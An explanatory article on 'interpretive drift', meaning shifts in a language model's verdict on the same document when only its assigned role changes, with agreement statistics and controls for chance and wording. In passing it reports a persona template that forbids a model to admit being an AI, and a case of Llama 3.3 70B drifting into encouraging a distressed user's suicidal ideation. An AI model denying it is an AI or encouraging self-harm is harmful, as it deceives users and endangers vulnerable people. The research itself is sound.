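# Interpretive drift in language models: how an assumed role changes the verdict on the same document

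## What is held fixed and what changes

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can judge a document, and its judgement may depend on the role it is told to play. Suppose someone pastes a twelve-page lease for a flat into a model, tells it to read as an impartial reader, and asks whether the lease is "acceptable" or "not acceptable". The model answers "acceptable". In a new conversation, the same person pastes in the same lease and asks the same question, but begins with "You are an adviser to tenants". This time the model answers "not acceptable". The example is invented, but *The Analyst in the Prompt* (Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in an audit of 3,575 company filings. When such a change is systematic, it is called interpretive drift.

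A prompt is all the text that a model receives before it answers: instructions, question, document, and any earlier turns of the conversation. Commercial products usually divide it into a system prompt and a user message. The developer writes the system prompt, which begins every conversation and is normally hidden from customers, and the customer types the user message. The code sample in Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a developer guide from the company that makes Claude, puts "You are a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python" in the system prompt field and a question about sorting a list in the user message field. The sentence about Python assigns the model a role, which is whatever the prompt says the model is. Anthropic advises developers that "even a single sentence makes a difference".

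Some roles are much longer. The template in *Persistent Personas?* (2025), a study of assigned characters in extended interactions, begins with "You are embodying the role of". It then tells the model to adopt the character's experiences, beliefs and vocabulary, and forbids it to admit to being an AI even when asked. The audit by Asaad and colleagues uses two sentences to assign the role of a short seller, an investor who profits when a share price falls. The first gives the occupation and its scepticism towards management, and the second directs the model to probe for accounting concerns, hidden liabilities and downside risk. This role therefore includes a list of things to look for as well as a viewpoint, and either could change the verdict. A role can also appear outside the system prompt. In the prompts that Asaad and colleagues print, the role line is in the user message, although their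 description of the method places it in the system prompt.

An older developer guide, Anthropic's *system prompts*, recommends roles for reading documents and gives an example close to the lease. With no role, Claude summarises a software licensing agreement and concludes that it "seems standard". Given the role of General Counsel at a large technology company, it advises against signing. Both replies report the same $500 cap on damages, but Claude treats it as typical in the first and grossly inadequate in the second. The replies also differ on what the contract provides, since Claude says in the first that the customer keeps its modifications and in the second that the vendor gains joint ownership of them. Anthropic offers the pair as an illustration, without measurements to support it. The second request also mentions that the software is for the company's core data infrastructure and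 asks for a professional opinion, so the example can't show how much of the change came from the role.

A developer can instead leave the model's own role neutral and describe the person being served in a user profile. For the lease, the profile might read "The user rents on a low income and often moves for work", in place of "You are an adviser to tenants". *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs*, a survey by Tseng, Huang and colleagues (2024), divides the research into role-playing, where the model is given a persona, and personalisation, where the model takes account of its user's persona. The two are easy to confuse because both involve a "persona". A profile may also accumulate without anyone deliberately writing it. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of the effects of personalisation over time, the system prompt instructs the chatbot to tailor its replies to what it already knows about the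 user whenever a survey or a summary of past conversations is on file.

Using a model as a judge means giving it a text, asking for a verdict in a fixed form, either a category or a score, and treating that verdict as a measurement. Researchers do this routinely with the output of other models. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) used a model to sort replies into three classes by how fully they played a character, and *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used one to grade replies from 0 to 3. Using models to interpret legal texts is more contentious. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) reports that a loose group of scholars, lawyers and judges has endorsed asking models what a term in a contract or statute means, and that a few would let models decide whole cases. The paper disagrees with them and argues that models are not yet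 fit for use in judges' chambers.

A verdict can answer either of two kinds of question. An evidence verdict answers a question about what the document shows, such as "Does this lease put more of the repair costs on the tenant than is usual?", and is meant to be the same for every reader. A recommendation answers a question such as "Should I sign it?" and may properly depend on the goals of the person asking. The label "acceptable" could mean either, and part of the trouble with the lease example is that nobody told the model which was meant.

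A twelve-page document fits into a prompt whole, but many systems use retrieval for longer ones. Software splits the document into passages and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. It converts the query in the same way and gives the model only the passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Asaad and colleagues used passages of about 400 tokens (word fragments, roughly 300 words) and gave the model the closest eight. If the query mentions the role, the role affects which passages the model receives, and this part of its effect is called evidence selection. In one Coca-Cola quarterly report, a passage about $15.4 billion in cash and similar holdings ranked second for a buy-and-hold investor's query. It ranked ninth for a short seller's query, one place too low to reach the model.

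Chance enters as well. A model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every candidate token and draws one of them with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is a setting called temperature. If only two candidates are in play and their scores differ by 1, the leader wins 73% of the draws at $T = 1$, 88% at $T = 0.5$, and practically all of them as $T$ approaches 0. New York University's guide for its own users, NYU's *Effect of Temperature*, has a model complete the phrase "The sun is shining and the sky is". At 0.1 the likely answer is always "blue"; at 2.0 the sky may turn "a really peculiar shade of chartreuse today".

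Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all randomness. *Method*, a page in Anthropic's software documentation, says that results at 0.0 "will not be fully deterministic". *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* found that accuracy varied by up to 15% across ten runs of five models with supposedly deterministic settings. According to NYU, reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, do not support the temperature setting at all. A model can therefore give two different verdicts on the same lease in the same role, so a single changed label after a change of role is weak evidence that the role caused it.

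### The definition

Interpretive drift is a systematic change in the verdict on identical text when only the assumed role changes. Write $m$ for the model and its settings, $q$ for the question and the form of answer, $d$ for the exact text that reaches the model, and $r$ for the role. Write $r_0$ for the neutral condition, the run in which the prompt casts the model as an impartial reader. Drift is present when the verdict $v$ follows a different probability distribution under the role than under the neutral condition:

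$$P(v \mid m, q, d, r) \neq P(v \mid m, q, d, r_0)$$

"Identical text" means that the model receives the same $d$ in each run, so two runs on one filing do not qualify if retrieval fetched different passages for each. A difference is "systematic" only if it is more than chance variation between runs and persists when the role is reworded. If "You are an adviser to tenants" and "You advise people who rent" produce different verdicts, the wording is affecting the verdict and the role itself may have no effect.

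This definition does not settle which verdict is right. In the role of adviser, the model may have caught a repair clause that the impartial reading missed, or it may have condemned an ordinary lease. The neutral condition is a point of comparison, and its verdict can also be wrong. Asaad and colleagues state that distance from their neutral run shows that a score moved, not that the moved score is wrong. An error in the neutral run affects that distance unless the other run shares it. In its licensing example, Anthropic even treats the reply without a role as the defective one, because that reply missed terms a lawyer would have caught.

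In their September 2026 audit, Asaad and colleagues use "interpretive drift" more narrowly. Their models gave each filing two scores between −1 and +1, one for what the evidence shows and one adapted to the user. The system prompt stipulated that the first "must not depend on the user". They define interpretive drift as movement in that first score when the role changes and the passages stay the same, so they are measuring a failure to follow an instruction. The wider definition also covers cases like the lease example, where the prompt called for one verdict and did not require it to be neutral.

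### What it is easily confused with

Interpretive drift is different from "persona drift", the usual name for a model slipping out of its normal character as a conversation goes on. Lu and colleagues found a direction in the internal activity of several models that tracks how far a model is behaving as its default assistant self. In one conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress, Llama 3.3 70B moved steadily away from that default and ended up encouraging suicidal ideation. Ding and colleagues looked for persona drift in long programming sessions. They copied a session at various points, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language, and then discarded it. A model that disclaims preferences in a fresh chat might now answer "Python". In one representative session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower on a 0–3 scale of assistant-like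 behaviour than they did after meaningless filler of the same length.

The two studies differ on programming, which Lu and colleagues found to keep models in their default character. That finding may hold for short exchanges but not over thousands of steps, and the two teams also measured different things. Persona drift is an unrequested change of character that comes from what has accumulated in the conversation, whereas in the lease example somebody sets the role on purpose. Running each judgement in a new conversation keeps persona drift out of the measurement.

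If one company's model accepts the lease and another's rejects it, both as impartial readers, then $m$ has changed and the result is not evidence about roles. The question must also stay fixed. *Not ready for the bench* (2025), a test of models on legal interpretation, found that varying the format of the question can lead a model to "wildly different conclusions". If the model or the phrasing of the question changes along with the role, the comparison cannot show which change caused the result.

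A model may also change its answer because it has new information. Suppose the tenant adds a letter in which the landlord waives the repair clause, and the verdict changes from "not acceptable" to "acceptable". The text has changed, and a verdict made without the letter would be worse.

### Why it matters

Suppose the tenant checks the lease on a renters' charity's website, and the landlord checks it on a letting agency's website. Both sites use the same model and present its reading as neutral, but their system prompts give it different roles. The tenant gets "not acceptable" and the landlord gets "acceptable". If they then argue, they will argue about the lease, although their readings differ because of a sentence in the system prompt that neither of them can see. Asaad and colleagues describe the same risk for personalised systems in general, where the hidden difference may be a stored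 user history instead of a role.

The sentence that assigns the role can also change overnight. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of how users regard system prompts, reproduces edits that xAI made to the system prompt of its "Ask Grok" function within a single week. Several parties can alter such a prompt at any time. Users see neither the edit nor its effect, so they may attribute the behaviour to the model itself. A tenant returning to the same website a week later could get a different reading of the same lease and have no way to find out why.

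The remaining questions are how much verdicts change when only the role changes, and when that change is bias rather than a fair answer to someone who needs something different from the document.

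## Measures of disagreement between verdicts

Measuring drift requires verdicts on many documents in both conditions. Suppose a model reads 100 leases as an impartial reader and accepts 60 of them. It then reads the same 100 as an adviser to tenants, and this time it rejects 18 of the 60 and accepts 3 of the 40 it had rejected, so it accepts 45 in all. These invented figures are enough to calculate the usual measures.

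| | Adviser accepts | Adviser rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial reader accepts | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Impartial reader rejects | 3 | 37 | 40 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

### Verdicts in categories

The flip rate is the share of documents whose verdict changes, and the net change is the difference between the two acceptance rates. Write $b$ for the leases that go from accepted to rejected, $c$ for those that go the other way, and $N$ for the total:

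$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{b+c}{N} = \frac{18+3}{100} = 21\%$$

$$\text{net change} = \frac{c-b}{N} = \frac{3-18}{100} = -15 \text{ points}$$

The flip rate measures how many verdicts changed but not in which direction, while the net change shows a direction but lets opposite flips cancel. If the adviser had rejected 9 leases that the impartial reader accepted and accepted 9 that it rejected, the flip rate would be 18%, almost the same as before, and the net change would be zero. The two acceptance rates alone would then suggest that the role had no effect, although 18 tenants would have received a different answer.

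It also helps to split the flip rate by the original verdict. In the first example, 30% of the accepted leases flip (18 of 60), compared with 7.5% of the rejected ones (3 of 40).

Some agreement would occur even between two readers who paid no attention to each other or to the leases, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed share of matching verdicts and $p_e$ the share expected from two independent readers with the same acceptance rates, then

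$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is 0.79. Two independent readers who accept 60% and 45% of leases would both accept $0.60 \times 0.45 = 0.27$ of them and both reject $0.40 \times 0.55 = 0.22$. So $p_e$ is 0.49, and kappa is $0.30/0.51$, or about 0.59. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than independent readers would reach.

Kappa is a poor measure of drift on its own. With 9 flips each way it is about 0.63, so it barely distinguishes a role that makes the model much stricter from one that leaves the acceptance rate unchanged. It also depends on how common each verdict is. Suppose the impartial reader had accepted 90 leases instead of 60, and the adviser again rejected 18 of the accepted ones and accepted 3 of the others. The flip rate and the net change would stay the same, but chance agreement would rise to 0.70 and kappa would fall to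 0.30. A lower kappa on one set of documents than on another may therefore be due more to the documents than to the role.

McNemar's test asks whether the net change is larger than chance would produce. Its null hypothesis is that the two conditions have equal acceptance rates. If so, a flip is as likely to go one way as the other, and the 79 leases with unchanged verdicts carry no information about the direction. The statistic uses only the flips:

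$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(18-3)^2}{21} \approx 10.7$$

If the null hypothesis were true, an imbalance this large would occur about once in a thousand such comparisons. The formula relies on an approximation that is less reliable when few verdicts flip. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared five versions of the test over 9,595 scenarios. The exact version, which adds up coin-toss probabilities, was too cautious. The mid-*p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided *p*-value, never exceeded its nominal 5% rate of false alarms and detected real differences almost as well as the approximate formula.

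For these 21 flips, which go mostly in one direction, the approximate, exact and mid-*p* versions of McNemar's test give similar p-values of 0.0011, 0.0015 and 0.0009. The choice of version matters when flips are rarer. In a medical example that Fagerland and colleagues rework, 8 of 21 children changed status after a transplant, 7 of them in one direction, and the three versions give 0.034, 0.070 and 0.039.

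McNemar's test detects only a net change, so its statistic is zero when 9 verdicts flip each way. This is a serious gap, because a role that reliably reverses the verdict on the same 18 leases is a clear case of interpretive drift, whichever way the reversals go. To detect it, a researcher has to run each role repeatedly and check that the same leases flip. A statistically significant result can also reflect a trivially small change. If 10,000 leases produced 1,110 flips one way and 990 the other, the statistic would be 6.9 and the *p*-value below 0.01, but the acceptance rate would have moved by only 1.2 points.

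### Grades and several roles

Many judges return a grade instead of a yes or no, and then some disagreements are worse than others. Plain kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as a full disagreement, the same as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives each pair of grades $i$ and $j$ a weight, usually the squared distance between them:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(k-1)^2}$$

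$O_{ij}$ is the observed share of documents with grade $i$ in one condition and $j$ in the other, $E_{ij}$ is the share expected from independent readers, and $k$ is the number of grades. On a five-point scale, a one-grade gap counts a sixteenth as much as a four-grade gap. This weighting can greatly change how strong the agreement appears. *CARD* (2026), a study of personalised text generation, compared a model's ratings with human ones on a five-point scale. For the same ratings, plain kappa averaged 0.38 and quadratic-weighted kappa averaged 0.62.

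This leniency is a drawback when measuring drift. Suppose the impartial reader gives 20 leases each of the grades 1 to 5, and the adviser marks every lease one grade lower, except those already at the bottom. Eighty of the 100 leases now have a worse grade. Plain kappa is exactly 0, as if the two readings were unrelated, although they rank the leases in almost the same order. Quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.80, which would normally pass for good agreement and so hides the uniform change in strictness.

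Cohen's kappa compares two conditions at a time. For more than two roles, researchers often turn to Krippendorff's alpha, which *From "Help" to Helpful* (2026), an assessment of language models for online mental-health services, used to check agreement among all its assessors:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between two verdicts on the same document, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between two verdicts drawn at random from the whole pool. Alpha works with categories, grades or scores, given a suitable definition of distance. It can also be computed when some verdicts are missing, for example where a model refuses to judge a lease in one role.

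Suppose the lease example has a third reader, an adviser to landlords, that accepts the 60 leases the impartial reader accepts, the 3 that only the tenants' adviser accepted, and 9 more. The two advisers disagree on 27 leases, the impartial reader and the tenants' adviser on 21, and the impartial reader and the landlords' adviser on 12. The average pairwise disagreement is 20% and the expected disagreement is about 49%, so alpha is 0.59. Alpha doesn't show that the landlords' adviser is much closer to the impartial reader than the tenants' adviser is, or that one adviser accepts more leases than the impartial reader and the other fewer. It treats raters as interchangeable, which suits a team of coders with one rulebook. Roles differ by design, so alpha can supplement the pairwise figures but can't replace them.

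### Scores

For numerical scores, let $s_{r,d}$ be the score of document $d$ in role $r$ and $s_{0,d}$ its score in the neutral condition. The signed shift keeps the direction of each difference, and the mean absolute shift drops it:

$$\text{signed shift}_r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_d (s_{r,d} - s_{0,d})$$

$$\text{mean absolute shift}_r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_d |s_{r,d} - s_{0,d}|$$

If a role raises one lease's score by 0.3 and lowers another's by 0.3, the signed shift is zero and the mean absolute shift is 0.3. The signed shift corresponds to net change, and the mean absolute shift corresponds to flip rate.

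A published "absolute" figure may be a third measure, the absolute value of each role's *average* shift. Asaad and colleagues use it because different roles push scores in opposite directions. In tests of DeepSeek-V3.1 where every role read the same passages, the short seller lowered the evidence score by 0.20 on average, and the long-only investor, who buys shares and never bets against them, raised it by 0.14. These two shifts average −0.03 with their signs and 0.17 without, and the second figure better reflects how much roles matter.

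Taking absolute values at that stage stops the shifts of different roles from cancelling each other, but shifts on different documents within one role can still cancel. The momentum trader, a role that attends to recent trends in a company's results, had an average shift near zero on most of the models. This could mean that the role has little effect. It could equally mean that the role raises the scores of firms whose earnings are accelerating and lowers the scores of the rest, as a momentum trader would be expected to.

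The third measure works one document at a time. The spread is the distance between the highest and the lowest score that any role gives it:

$$\text{spread}_d = \max_r s_{r,d} - \min_r s_{r,d}$$

Across nine roles, Asaad and colleagues found a mean spread of 0.594 when each role fetched its own passages and 0.443 when all roles read the same ones, on a scale 2 units long. On DeepSeek-V3.1, the spread was largest for a quarterly report from Cooper Companies, a healthcare firm. The report's scores ranged from −0.60 to +0.85, a spread of 1.45, when each role fetched its own passages.

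Spread is useful for finding the documents most prone to drift, but it overstates drift in general because it depends only on the two most extreme roles and tends to grow as roles are added. Chance also inflates it. If nine roles had no effect and their scores varied at random with a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected spread would still be about 0.30. Chance inflates the mean absolute shift less, to about 0.11 in the same case, and the signed shift would average zero. Running the audit at temperature zero should have kept this variation small, but measuring it would require repeated runs.

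### Rankings and levels

Sometimes only the order matters. A housing charity with time to challenge ten leases needs the ten worst, whatever their scores. Kendall's tau compares two orderings of the same $n$ items by checking every pair. If $C$ pairs stand in the same order in both rankings and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, then, as *From "Help" to Helpful* gives it,

$$\tau = \frac{2(C-D)}{n(n-1)}$$

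Five leases make ten pairs. If the adviser swaps only two adjacent leases, nine pairs keep their order and one is reversed, so tau is 0.8. Without ties, the share of reversed pairs is $(1-\tau)/2$, so a tau of 0.9 means that one pair in twenty is reversed. Tau does not depend on where in the ranking a swap happens, so exchanging first and second place lowers it as much as exchanging the last two.

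Tau also doesn't detect a uniform shift in scores. Suppose the model scores leases from −1 to +1, accepts those above 0, and scores every lease exactly 0.2 lower when it acts as the tenants' adviser. The order is unchanged, so tau is 1, but every accepted lease that originally scored 0.2 or less is now rejected. The flip rate is 18% if 18 of the 100 leases are in that range, and zero if none are. The same shift can therefore be harmless for one set of documents and serious for another, and neither the flip rate nor tau measures its size. A study of drift in scores should report the signed shift, the rank correlation, and the flip rate at whatever cut-off people will use.

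In their audit, Asaad and colleagues also distinguish the level of the scores from their ranking. Within each role, they sorted filings into fifths by score and followed the share prices for a year. After adjusting for the market, they found that the top fifth outperformed the bottom fifth by 2.96 percentage points on average across roles and models. The gap was still 2.72 points for the short seller, a role that sharply lowers scores on most of the models. They conclude that roles shift the level of the scores but leave the ranking within each role informative.

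That is a weaker finding than an unchanged ranking, because two orderings can both predict returns and still differ. The audit gives no tau between roles, but its figures suggest that the orderings did differ. If every role had ranked the filings identically, the same companies would have filled the top and bottom fifths each time, and the gap in returns would have been the same for every role. On DeepSeek-V3.1, the gap ranged from −1.40 points for the risk manager to +5.30 for the credit analyst. Some of that range may come from ties, which Asaad and colleagues broke at random because the scores fall on a coarse grid.

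### Relevance judges with assigned roles

Grades and rankings both matter in search evaluation. To compare search systems, researchers run the same queries through each one, have judges grade the relevance of the returned documents, and score a system higher the nearer it places relevant documents to the top. Language models now do some of this grading. Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, tested how an assigned role affects the grades and the resulting order of the systems.

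Their point of comparison was UMBRELA, a standard prompt for grading relevance. They kept that prompt and put one sentence in front of it, "You are acting as", followed by one of five roles:

- a person whose concerns match the query
- an expert in its subject area
- an "orthogonal" assessor, deliberately remote from the query
- a verifier who favours well-supported claims
- a professional rater of search quality

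For a query on whether teachers should notify parents about state testing, one matching role was a single parent troubled by exam stress, and one orthogonal role was a nightclub interior designer. The first three roles came in two versions, drawn from two collections of ready-made descriptions, which made eight role conditions. Six models, run at temperature zero, judged the results of 54 mostly short, factual queries (DL20) and 86 longer, open-ended ones (RAG24). Every condition used the same summary of each document, about 80 tokens long, which holds the text fixed but may remove details that would have mattered under a particular role.

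Quadratic-weighted kappa between the roles and the standard judge was highest for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, and GPT-4o-mini was similarly stable. Kappa was substantially lower for the two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. GPT-4o did not fit this pattern, since its agreement was moderate to high on the short queries but dropped on the open-ended ones, especially in the roles of verifier and professional rater. The orthogonal roles tended to cause the largest departures. Mohtadi and colleagues describe most of the movement as local changes in strictness and interpretation, with few outright reversals. Quadratic weights penalize small changes only lightly, so kappa may be high even when many grades differ from the standard judge's by one step.

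Assigning a role did not reliably increase agreement with human grades. For each query, the study compared weighted kappa against human labels with and without the role. The largest average gain was 0.039, for Qwen 2.5 72B in an orthogonal role on DL20. The largest loss was 0.193, for Qwen 2.5 7B in the same version of that role on the same queries. GPT-4o's agreement fell in all eight conditions on both sets, by 0.043 to 0.116.

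Mohtadi and colleagues then ranked the competing search systems by each judge's grades and compared each ranking with the one from human grades. The table gives Kendall's tau for the standard judge and the lowest and highest tau among the eight role conditions. The last column gives the average number of places a role moved a system from its rank under the standard judge.

| Model | DL20: standard | DL20: roles | RAG24: standard | RAG24: roles | Places moved (DL20 / RAG24) |
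|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.937 | 0.866–0.952 | 0.903 | 0.857–0.944 | 1.56 / 1.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.928 | 0.932–0.951 | 0.913 | 0.896–0.922 | 1.10 / 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.932 | 0.911–0.946 | 0.900 | 0.922–0.958 | 0.80 / 2.21 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.936 | 0.921–0.942 | 0.902 | 0.892–0.953 | 0.86 / 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.902 | 0.627–0.849 | 0.853 | 0.741–0.824 | 5.19 / 4.17 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.896 | 0.812–0.932 | 0.925 | 0.834–0.968 | 2.15 / 2.01 |

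Tau stayed at or above 0.857 in every role for the four larger models. Their estimates of the systems' quality mostly moved up or down together, so the order of the systems changed little. For Llama 3.1 8B, however, tau fell from 0.902 to 0.627 in the role of verifier on DL20. Ignoring ties, this means the share of system pairs in the wrong order rose from about 5% to about 19%. Tau for Qwen 2.5 7B varied erratically with the role, from the highest value in the table to some of the lower ones.

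A ranking could have a high tau and still differ from the human ranking near the top. The study also reports rank-biased overlap, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the first few places. For Llama 3.1 70B on RAG24, one subject-expert role had a tau of 0.946 and an overlap of 0.992 with the human ranking, while one orthogonal role had a tau of 0.922 but an overlap of only 0.644. Individual systems could also move far even when the overall order changed little. GPT-4o moved one system 17 places on RAG24, and Llama 3.1 8B moved one 32 places on DL20. In only 7 of the 472 combinations of system and role on DL20 did the system move in the same direction in all six models, so a developer could not predict from the role alone whether it would help or hurt their system.

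The evidence for a link with model size is limited. Only two of the six models are small, and the worse of them, Llama 3.1 8B, was also the most role-sensitive of the twelve models that Asaad and colleagues audited, so it may be unusual in ways other than size. Their audit included newer models and found no steady improvement with size. The relevance study appeared in 2026, but its models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) all date from 2024. Its exact values apply to that generation, and current models would need to be tested separately.

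### Matching the measure to the question

A tenant whose lease was judged "acceptable" wants to know how often a different role would have rejected it. The flip rate among accepted leases measures this (30% in the example), but kappa and tau do not. The charity that runs the website wants to know whether its choice of role makes the service stricter overall. For that it needs the net change with McNemar's test, or the signed shift if the model returns scores. If its staff use the output only to decide which leases to read first, they can ignore a uniform shift and should use tau or, better, the overlap between the top ten leases under each role.

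Someone auditing a product with many possible roles will want the spread, to choose which documents to send to a human reader, and the pairwise flip rates, to see which roles disagree. Kappa and alpha are most useful for comparison with human readers, because studies of human annotators commonly report them. Even then, they should be reported with the acceptance rates, because a low value could reflect either a role that strongly affects the verdicts or a set of leases that nearly everyone accepts.

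## Telling a role effect from chance and from wording

In the lease example, 21 of 100 verdicts changed when the model read as an adviser to tenants instead of as an impartial reader. The two sets of readings also came from separate runs, and each used only one of the many sentences that could have assigned its role. Before attributing the changes to the role, researchers need to measure the noise floor, which is how many verdicts change when they rerun the same prompt and how many change when they reword it without altering its meaning.

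### Why temperature zero does not remove chance

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists using models as judges among the cases where temperature zero does not make verdicts repeatable, though researchers who do this often assume that it does.

The failure begins because computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. With rounding to three significant figures, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each sum rounds down to 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A model adds up very long lists of numbers to score each token.

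Rounding would not make scores vary between runs if the additions always happened in the same order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), which draws on work by He and collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab, traces the remaining variation to how servers group requests. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and its software may add the numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The scores for a lease can therefore depend slightly on how many other requests arrive at the same time.

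These differences are tiny, and at temperature zero they change a token only when two candidates are almost tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how token probabilities varied across several chips, batch sizes and models, and found the variation negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A lease that the model finds plainly acceptable should therefore get the same verdict on every run, but a borderline one may not. Runs have more opportunities to diverge when the model writes out its reasoning first, because one changed word can affect every word after it. Many such changes are harmless. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that replacing "the" with "that" need not affect the final answer.

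Some software keeps the same order of addition at every batch size, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving frameworks have begun to adopt it. It is slower. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that required exact repeatability forced the whole batch onto the slower software and cut the server's output by 56%. Researchers who run their own models may accept the slowdown. Rerunning the same prompt would then never change the verdict on a lease, but a small change to the prompt could still reverse a borderline verdict.

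### The controls

Researchers have long known that models react to harmless changes to a prompt. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sclar and colleagues found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between prompts with the same meaning in 2023. An added space or a different punctuation mark could be enough to cause a gap. The 76-point figure is the worst case for models of that time, so a new study has to measure its own noise floor.

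The simplest control is to run the neutral prompt again. If the verdict changes on 5 of the 100 leases, a similar number of changes under the adviser prompt could also be due to chance. On a commercial service, it helps to spread the runs over different times of day, since server load varies and can affect the output. Alternating neutral and adviser runs also keeps an unannounced model update from affecting only one condition.

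The next control rewords "You are an impartial reader" as "You read documents without taking anyone's side", and 9 leases flip. This figure already includes chance, because the reworded prompt is also a new run, so the noise floor for wording is 9 and not 14. The adviser's role needs rewording as well, for example to "You advise people who rent". Several versions of each role are better than one, since a single paraphrase may be unusually close to the original or far from it.

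*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compares the advice a model gives when told that it is a native speaker of a language with the advice it gives when answering in that language. It controls for wording by testing three versions of the role on 100 prompts, in 12 languages and with two models. When the models had to choose between fixed actions, the size of the difference varied with the wording, but under every version they favoured confrontation more, and redirection less, than when they answered in the language. A study with only one wording could have found the correct direction but substantially misestimated the size.

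Averaging over thousands of documents removes most of the chance variation, but any peculiarity in a role's wording affects every document and stays in the average. For the roles with the strongest effects, Asaad and colleagues report t-statistics (the average shift divided by its standard error) above 20, where anything above about 2 is already unlikely to be chance. This is convincing evidence that those prompts moved the scores, but weaker evidence that the occupations did, because the prompts also contain instructions. The long-only investor prompt, for instance, includes the instruction to "lean toward identifying upside drivers". The audit lists its use of a single family of prompt templates as a limitation. One way to separate the two influences is to give an impartial reader the same instructions without the occupation.

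A placebo role tests whether any role would have had the same effect. It should match the real role in length and form but be irrelevant to the task, as in "You are a collector of antique clocks". If the placebo flips the verdict on about 9 leases, it has no effect beyond that of rewording. If it flips 18, most of the adviser's 21 flips may have little to do with the role's focus on tenants.

An inert placebo is hard to find. In the relevance study by Mohtadi and colleagues, the deliberately irrelevant "orthogonal" roles tended to change the grades most. In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions under 41 roles, many of which described only an identity, such as "a man" or "an old person". None of the correct answers depended on the role. Switching between identities within one group still changed which questions the models answered correctly,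 even for the larger models tested. Guerra-Solano and Li conclude that the roles themselves affect stability. However, they ran each combination only once, so we can't tell how many answers would have changed if they had run the same role again. A lease study would benefit from using several placebos and rerunning each one.

Researchers also need to check that every role received the same text. Asaad and colleagues logged an identifier for every passage each run received. When all roles shared a neutral query, they received identical sets of passages. When the query included the role, the median overlap was about 0.66, where 1 means identical sets. Matching identifiers are good evidence that the runs received the same passages. A stricter check is to remove the sentence that assigns the role and compare the rest of the prompt byte by byte. This would also catch a stray space, or a lease that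 lost its last page because a longer role description left too little room in the prompt.

If the model judges many leases in one conversation, earlier leases can influence later verdicts. Tosato and colleagues found that rearranging a questionnaire shifted a model's answers only when the earlier questions stayed in the conversation, so judging each lease in a new conversation avoids the problem. The order of the answer options can also affect the verdict. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) used GPT-4o to label other models' answers and found that reversing the options affected some labels, mainly those GPT-4o gave with low confidence. Every role should see "acceptable" and "not acceptable" in the same order, or in both orders equally often.

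Finally, all roles should use the same output format, and answers that break it should be counted separately. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, took tasks from real conversations and ran each one with and without its role. They kept the task and its constraints, such as a word limit or a machine-readable format, the same. Adding the role lowered strict compliance with those constraints in all eight models, by 17 to 30 percentage points. If the tenants' adviser responds to six leases with an essay on renters' rights and no verdict, recording those answers as "not acceptable" would add six rejections that the model never made.

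The wording of a role can have the same effect. Guerra-Solano and Li marked unreadable answers as wrong. For the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, 13% of answers were unreadable when the prompt only named the role, and 26% were when it also told the model to mirror the role's knowledge and abilities. For the version with 14 billion parameters, about 0.1% were unreadable.

### What 21 minus 9 means

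The adviser role changes the verdict on 21 leases and rewording changes it on 9, an excess of 12 for the role. The number of leases whose verdict changed because of the role could be much larger than 12.

Suppose that across repeated runs and harmless rewordings the model accepts a given lease with probability $p$ as an impartial reader and $q$ as the tenants' adviser. Two neutral readings disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. A neutral reading and an adviser's reading disagree with probability $p(1-q)+q(1-p)$. The lease's expected contribution to the excess is the difference:

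$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)-2p(1-p) = (q-p)(1-2p)$$

A lease that the impartial reader always accepts and the adviser always rejects contributes 1. A lease with $p = 0.5$ contributes nothing, whatever the adviser decides. The contribution can also be negative. If the impartial reader accepts a lease 80% of the time and an adviser to landlords accepts it every time, the role has made acceptance more likely but disagreement less likely, and the lease contributes −0.12.

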